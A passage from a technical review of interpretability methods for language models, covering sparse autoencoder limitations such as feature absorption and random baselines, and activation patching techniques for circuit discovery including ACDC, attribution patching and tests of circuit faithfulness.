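They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of a layer 3 SAE looks like a "starts with S" feature and is active on most such tokens, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. To test whether feature 1085 carries the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. Feature 1085 points only slightly along the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as far as feature 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly. Ablating feature 1085 hurt the model's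 ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating it made no significant difference.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the typical result as a feature that responds to 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Looking at the examples that activate the feature most strongly won't reveal this, because the missed words aren't among them. Someone using a feature to detect deception could therefore miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features.

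A feature's failure to activate isn't always evidence of absorption, though. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports on ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active features per token. In these SAEs, the feature that best matched a letter responded to only 9% to 70% of its tokens. It missed the rest because the SAEs had no feature for the letter, not because another feature had absorbed them.

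### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random weights its training starts from. The fullest evidence is Paulo and Belrose's paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. The paper tracks a JumpReLU SAE's explained variance, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. An SAE seems able to achieve most of its accuracy by making good use of whatever directions it starts with. A feature that recurs across runs is therefore more likely to be one of the network's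 units than a feature from a single run.

### When an SAE can recover the true features

Suppose the superposition hypothesis is exactly right, and the activations are sums of true features' directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when an SAE would recover them. They analysed a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. Let x be the list of the true features' strengths and W the matrix whose columns are their directions. If the directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, an optimal encoder is the transpose of W, and the feature activations are

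ReLU(WᵀW x)

This is the readout from the triangle example, and it has the same weakness. If the triangle's features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE's activations for them are 0.3, 0 and 0. Two of the features therefore appear to be absent, even though the SAE has the right three directions.

In another of their examples, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 read out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. There is no L1 penalty here, so the shrinkage it causes can't explain the error. A better method couldn't recover the original strengths from the same activation alone, because 1.0 in one direction and 0.8 in the other produce the same activation as 0.2 in the first direction alone.

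Cui and colleagues proved that this SAE recovers the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, when two features are almost never active at once. If the dictionary is also exactly as large as the number of true features, the solution is unique. They conclude that, outside that limit, an SAE approximates the features.

Their remedy is to weight the reconstruction error separately for each coordinate i of the activation:

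loss = Σ γᵢ² (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the coordinate's actual and reconstructed values. Coordinates that mix many features get a smaller weight γᵢ because interference distorts them most. These coordinates aren't known in advance, so Cui and colleagues treat high variance as a sign that a coordinate is relatively unmixed. On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE recovered the true strengths better than an ordinary one when features were often active together. On the small language model Pythia-160M, it raised the average score for automatic descriptions by 3.8 percentage points. The artificial test is more convincing because the researchers could compare its result with the true features.

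Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder artificial test. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were active equally often, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) found almost none, and BatchTopK matched only 3. These three SAEs still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

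The TopK result shows that the task was possible, and that an SAE can find features' directions even when the features aren't active one at a time. But real features are unlikely to be equally common. When the researchers made some features far more common than others, the share of features TopK found fell to 43%, and the other three SAEs found 7% to 9%. All four had an explained variance of 0.71, and they found almost only the most common features. If real models are similar, a dictionary could rebuild most of an activation and still miss most of what the model represents.

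### SAEs on untrained networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers judge SAE features by whether they seem meaningful. This is good evidence only if SAE features from an untrained network would seem less meaningful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of several random versions. One random version was the model before training. Another replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence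 of a token, so that repeated tokens had different vectors.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. Descriptions for the control scored close to chance, but those for the random models often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. A random network still gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it preserves information about the current token, and an SAE can find easily described features that respond to particular tokens.

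Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Trained models therefore have features that random ones lack, but an average description score does not reflect them.

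### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. They compared these with normally trained SAEs on three tests besides explained variance:

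- The description score was the share of passages for which a language model, given only a description, correctly predicted whether the feature was active.
- The probing score measured how accurately the single best feature identified something like the sentiment or language of a text.
- The editing score measured whether swapping some feature values could change one fact and leave others alone, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

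The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 160 features active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average description score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

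Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They use the best baseline for each test, taking the probing score from the random decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen directions also aren't very random, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. However, the editing score was still 0.68 when the limit was 0.95, or 18 degrees. In 30 comparisons across three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing.

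Training therefore helps, but the experiment undermines the use of good scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's units. The random versions score nearly as well, and there is little reason to think they have found those units. With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to track sentiment fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and suggest that any new design should beat the random versions by a clear margin.

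### Detecting and steering

If SAE features were a model's own units, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples or generalise better to new data than one built on the raw activations. Engels tested for both advantages and found neither. None of Chanin and colleagues' SAEs had features that identified first letters as well as linear probes did.

The largest comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write texts that did or didn't contain each concept. They then tested how well various methods detected each concept and steered the model towards it. To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream as the model wrote. A language model scored each response on whether it contained the concept,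 followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score ran from 0 to 2, and was zero if any of the three scores was zero.

Detection scores in the table are the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute.

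| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the example texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this only matched the score from counting words, and it didn't improve steering at all. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that recognises a concept well may do little to produce it.

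In reply, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would help with steering as well. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than difference in means had there, but prompting still did better.

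The comparison gives the SAEs an advantage, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that had a well-matched feature, whereas LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Their more interesting result is that it made little difference whether they also filtered the features by their effect on the model's output. Features chosen only because they responded to a topic often made the model write about it.

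However, the link between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well they steer a model is weak. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well the features steered. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE whose features could be described better also steered better. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent among the least sparse.

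Wang and colleagues then looked only at features that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token. These steered about 50% better than features chosen by the best earlier method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. One likely reason is that the interpretability score depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the decoder's direction.

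### SAEs as a tool for discovery

Most defenders of SAEs now claim, more modestly, that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Probes and difference in means need labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind. Wu and colleagues name this as an advantage of SAEs and see the two approaches as complementary.

Using SAEs, Engels found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and confirmed that the models use these circles. Although SAEs led to this discovery, no single SAE feature could be the network's own unit here, because a circle takes up two dimensions and each feature is only one direction.

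In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga says he thinks researchers have overreacted to the bad results, although SAEs haven't helped him in his own research. He takes the results on random transformers as a sign that automatic descriptions are still poor, and expects them to improve as language models do. He also points out that an SAE's errors don't necessarily invalidate an analysis of how a model produces a particular behaviour. Researchers can add an "error node" containing the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, so that the features and the error add up exactly to the original activation. If the error node matters for the behaviour, they know that the features have missed something relevant to it.

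## How activation patching finds a circuit

A neuron or an SAE feature can have an obvious meaning and still have no effect on a particular behaviour. Researchers looking for a circuit therefore start from the behaviour, such as writing "are" after a plural subject, and work out which components it depends on.

### The model as a graph

Researchers first describe the model's computation as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another that receives its output. Because every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it, each node has an edge to every later one. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for the behaviour under study.

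The nodes are often MLP layers and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from each earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the head attends to that key's position, meaning it copies more of that position's value vector. Even GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, has 32,491 edges when a head's query, key and value are counted as separate inputs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

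### One patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. Suppose we want to know whether a certain neuron helps a model choose between "are" and "is". Arora and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". Call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one, and measure the model's choice by

m = logit("are") − logit("is")

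A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Here, m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", so if m is 3, "are" is about 20 times (e³) as likely as "is". A component that raises both logits by the same amount has no effect on m.

With invented numbers, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The parent" and save its activations. The neuron's activation at the last token is 1, and m is −2.
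2. Run the model on "The parents". The neuron's activation is now 4, and m is 3.
3. Run the model on "The parents" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with 1. The later layers carry on as usual from the altered residual stream, and m comes out at 2.2.
4. Compare the results. The patch lowered m by 0.8, which is 16% of the gap of 5 between the two prompts.

Researchers then repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

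Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A neuron that detects English text has the same activation on both, so patching it changes nothing, whereas zero ablation might badly damage the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how researchers can therefore choose what to look for by choosing the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", they can use a prompt about the Louvre to find the components that deal with the landmark, or the same sentence in Italian to find those that deal with the language.

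The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly defines the task. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of replacing a name in the prompt with a random one. The experiment then shows how the model picks the right name over a random one, which may involve different components from choosing between two names in the sentence.

### Patching in the other direction

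The experiment above put a corrupted value into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Noising tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose a behaviour depends on components A and B.

| How the model uses A and B | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
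|---|---|---|
| It needs both | The behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either is enough | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings matter. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron still receives the wrong word in place of "Peace". Restoring only the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the earlier components are irrelevant.

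An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. To study a single edge, researchers use path patching, which sends the replacement value to one chosen receiver and the original value to all others. This can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through another head.

### A circuit found by hand

The best-known example of a full circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model scored the correct name higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

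The researchers used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find first the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
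| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
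| Backup name movers | Do the name movers' job if those are missing |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

The researchers tested these descriptions separately from the patching. For example, they calculated what each of the three name movers would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

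To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

The circuit contains no neurons, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact. Removing any one MLP layer after the first usually left the model able to do the task, but removing all of these later layers together did not. Neurons are therefore involved, but the circuit doesn't show which ones or how.

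### ACDC

Finding a circuit this way takes a lot of work by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input:

1. Take a node and one of its incoming edges.
2. Cut the edge by giving the node the sender's value from the corrupted run. Keep all earlier cuts in place.
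3. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the cut-down model.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move on to the next edge, and to the next node once this one has no edges left to try.

If G is the full graph, H the current subgraph and H_new the subgraph without the edge, the condition for removing the edge is

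KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.02, earlier cuts have raised the divergence to 0.10, and cutting the next edge raises it to 0.11. That edge is left out of the circuit because the increase is only 0.01. Thousands of such cuts can add up to a large divergence, so the threshold for single edges doesn't guarantee that the final circuit behaves like the model.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number greater than 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, because removing them increases that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

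ACDC needs at least one forward pass (one run of the model) for every edge on every prompt. For GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is more than three million runs. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that for the larger GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position of one 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, and patching every neuron would take about 30 million.

### Estimating effects from gradients

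Nanda's solution was to estimate the effects instead of measuring them. If h is an activation's clean value and h′ its corrupted value, then

estimated effect = (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h

The gradient ∂m/∂h is the rate at which m changes with h, evaluated on the clean run. In the "parents" example, the activation goes from 4 to 1, a change of −3. If the gradient is 0.25, the estimated change in m is −3 × 0.25 = −0.75, close to the measured −0.8. If a component's output is a vector, the estimate is the sum of these products over its coordinates.

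A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, provides the gradients for all activations at once. Attribution patching therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation for the heads of GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000. The estimates are also additive, so an MLP layer's estimate is the sum of its neurons' estimates. Real patching effects often don't add up in this way.

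Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges. In edge attribution patching, or EAP, the estimate for an edge from node u to node v is

(z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v m

Here z_u and z_u′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇_v m is the gradient of m with respect to v's input. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge changes it by exactly z_u′ − z_u. EAP approximates only the effect of this change on m. It ranks the edges by the absolute value of their estimates and keeps the top ones.

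On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model where Syed and colleagues could also measure the real effects, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice their size. The researchers suggest removing most edges with EAP and then running ACDC on the rest.

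### Where the estimates part

A simple example shows how a gradient can overestimate an effect. Suppose the metric depends on one activation as

m = ReLU(2h − 1)

and patching changes h from 1 to 0. The metric goes from ReLU(1) = 1 to ReLU(−1) = 0, so it falls by exactly 1. At h = 1 the gradient is 2, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 2. It extends the slope at h = 1 all the way to h = 0, although the metric stops falling halfway.

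Patching in the other direction gives a worse estimate, because the gradient at h = 0 is 0. The estimated effect is therefore 0, although restoring h to 1 raises the metric by 1. Nanda considers false negatives like this more harmful than overestimates. Researchers can check the highest-scoring components with real patching, but they have no reason to look again at one that scored zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching produces significant numbers of false negatives and modifies the method to address both.

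Integrated gradients are a more accurate alternative. They replace the gradient at one end with its average over the whole path:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) × average of ∂m/∂h between h′ and h

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the lower half of the path and 2 for the upper half, so the average is 1 and the predicted fall is 1. This prediction is exact because, when a single activation moves and everything else stays fixed, the average gradient times the distance equals the total change. In practice, researchers average over a few points, which introduces some error. With the five points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the predicted fall is 1.2.

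Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP. For s steps, the EAP-IG estimate for an edge is

(z_u′ − z_u) · (1/s) Σ ∇_v m(e′ + (k/s)(e − e′)), with k running from 1 to s

where e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. Five steps were enough in their experiments, so it remains much cheaper than patching every edge.

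The guarantee of exactness doesn't carry over, however, because blending the prompts changes all the activations at once, not just the one under study. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller than EAP's. But EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the real effects, above 0.8 on every task, and it better identified the few dozen most important edges. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its metric. EAP would give every edge a score of zero with this metric, because the divergence without a patch is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

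EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits on all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, and much better on some. EAP's subject–verb agreement circuits, for instance, were useless below 1,000 edges. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while a circuit based on real patching quickly passed 80%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a wider gap. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. This seems to conflict with Syed and colleagues' result, but they measured agreement with earlier circuits, and a circuit can contain most of the expected edges and still fail because it lacks a crucial one.

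### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the cost of attribution patching but changes how it computes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, the estimate is

(h′ − h) × ∂m_frozen/∂h

where m_frozen is the metric in a copy of the model whose nonlinear parts have become fixed multipliers. For example, Swish multiplies an input of z = 3 by 0.953, and RelP keeps this multiplier at 0.953 as z changes. If z falls to 0, Swish falls from 2.86 to 0. RelP predicts a fall of 3 × 0.953, which is also 2.86, whereas the ordinary gradient at z = 3 is 1.09 and predicts 3.26. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the number by which normalisation divides.

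Products need a separate rule. The neuron from the first section had a gate value of 2.86 and an input value of 2, so its activation was about 5.7. If both values fall to 0, the activation falls by about 5.7. But adding the gradient estimates for the two values gives a fall of 2.86 × 2 + 2 × 2.86, or about 11.4, which counts the same loss twice. RelP halves the gradient through each factor, which gives the right total.

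These rules are exact for changes to zero but only approximate for others. In the ReLU example, RelP would freeze the ReLU's multiplier at 1 and predict a fall of 2, as the plain gradient does.

In real models, RelP often estimates patching effects far better than attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs with the real patching effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because RelP freezes the attention weights and so ignores part of what a head does.

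Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the plain gradient instead. They found that most of its error comes from nonlinearities in the later layers, so the shape of the patched neuron's own activation function says little about how large the error will be. Their remedy is to add the next term of the Taylor series, which for a single activation is

½ (h′ − h)² × ∂²m/∂h²

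If m = h² and h goes from 1 to 0, the plain estimate is −2, the correction is +1 and their sum is the true effect, −1. The correction wouldn't help in the ReLU example, where the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, but current models mostly use smooth functions. Applying the correction in five small steps on Llama-3.1-8B reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang suggest estimating the correction's size relative to the plain estimate, and applying the correction only where its relative size is large.

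### Testing the whole circuit

Scores for single components or edges are a way of proposing a circuit. To test the proposal, researchers intervene on many components at once. They ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives, and ablate the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour disappears:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

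M is the intact model, C the circuit alone, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component in the graph ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the logit difference is 3 in the intact model, 2.7 with the circuit alone, 0.6 without the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness measures whether it is necessary. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either copy is enough, a circuit consisting of one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because the model does just as well without the circuit.

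Both numbers depend on the kind of ablation. Besides zero and mean ablation, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, lists replacing an activation with its value from another input. Hanna and colleagues take the replacement value from the corrupted prompt.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, for instance if a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues argue that someone looking for the components that help with a task wants the highest possible faithfulness, but someone trying to explain what the model does should treat 1.2 as just as wrong as 0.8. They therefore score each method on both its average faithfulness and its average distance from 1, computed over circuits of many sizes. Gradient-based methods and methods that use training to learn which edges to keep did best on their benchmark.

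A large drop after ablating a circuit doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit was special, since removing any large set of components does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this by also ablating a random set of the same size and with the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

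If the model is right 90% of the time, 80% with the random set removed and 30% with the circuit removed, necessity is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.56. Without the control, the circuit would seem responsible for the full drop of 60 percentage points, 10 of which are general damage.

The IOI circuit shows how much the choice of test matters. On its own, it had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it was better when judged by faithfulness alone.

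Wang and colleagues' original test of completeness tells the two apart. It requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, removing K affects the circuit and the whole model alike. In symbols, with F as the average logit difference,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. The later formula checks only the case where K is the whole circuit. If K is the set of name movers, the full model still works because the backup heads take over, but the simpler circuit fails. The 26-head circuit passed this test, and also did well when the researchers chose K at random. When they searched for the worst possible K, however, they found sets for which the gap was as large as 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

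Even so, Wang and colleagues could use the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating the right answer should make it choose the wrong name more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John", the model made this mistake only 0.4% of the time.

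## What a patching result does not settle

The usual conclusion from a patching experiment, that a component does or doesn't cause a behaviour, can be wrong even when the measurement is exact. The result depends not only on the component but also on the prompts, the replacement value and how the rest of the model reacts to the patch.

### When either of two neurons is enough

Suppose two neurons, A and B, have activations of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is

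m = min(A + B, 1)

Either neuron alone is enough to keep m at 1, so noising the neurons one at a time suggests that neither matters, while denoising them one at a time suggests that each is fully responsible. Ablating both lowers m to 0.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a less exact example of the same thing. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole layers can also compensate for each other. When they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation still detects the original layer but makes it appear less than a third as important as it is. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact model or the ones that take over after the ablation. Patching can't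 answer this, because the answer depends on what "responsible" means.

Compensation is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it on ordinary pretraining text after ablating single heads, though it was imperfect and noisy. It doesn't always require a dedicated backup. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda traced it partly to normalisation and partly to small sets of neurons. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation removes a large vector and the stream shrinks, the divisor shrinks too, which scales up everything else in the stream, including any other contribution to the right answer.

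### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of redundancy to explain why so many circuits are faithful but incomplete. It sorts the edges entering a node into three kinds of gate. At an AND gate the node needs all its inputs, at an OR gate any one is enough, and at an ADDER gate each contributes a share of the effect.

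A circuit can reproduce a behaviour if it includes every edge into the AND and ADDER gates and one edge into each OR gate. Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour only if the circuit includes every edge into the OR and ADDER gates and at least one into each AND gate. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard all but one edge into each OR gate, and the discarded edges can still produce the behaviour after the circuit is removed.

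When two edges form an OR, the order in which ACDC searches decides which one it keeps, because cutting one makes the other essential. Attribution patching may find neither. In the example above, m doesn't change when A falls slightly below 1, because B alone keeps it at its maximum. The same holds for B, so the gradient that attribution patching relies on is zero for both neurons.

Chen and colleagues' remedy combines noising, which finds AND and ADDER edges, with denoising, which finds OR and ADDER edges. They tested it on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and a method that learns which edges to keep. On three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, while faithfulness was about the same. In the IOI circuit, the edges into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function,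 while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

The labels are less certain than the improvement in completeness. Chen and colleagues call an edge "AND" if only noising finds it and "OR" if only denoising does. Both methods should find an ADDER edge, so if one narrowly misses it, the edge gets the wrong label. They also acknowledge that real circuits may contain other gates, such as XOR.

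### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the disagreement between noising and denoising directly. For a given component, write

noising effect = m(clean run) − m(clean run with the component corrupted)

denoising effect = m(corrupted run with the component restored) − m(corrupted run)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

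The denoising effect is the component's contribution while everything else stays corrupted. The interaction is how much this contribution changes when the rest of the model also has the clean information. For two neurons that go from 0 to 1, the three gates give the following results.

| Gate | Metric | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(A + B − 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
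| OR | min(A + B, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream always carries other information past the component that a researcher patches. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction equals

δ_M · H δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar, and zero when the later layers respond linearly.

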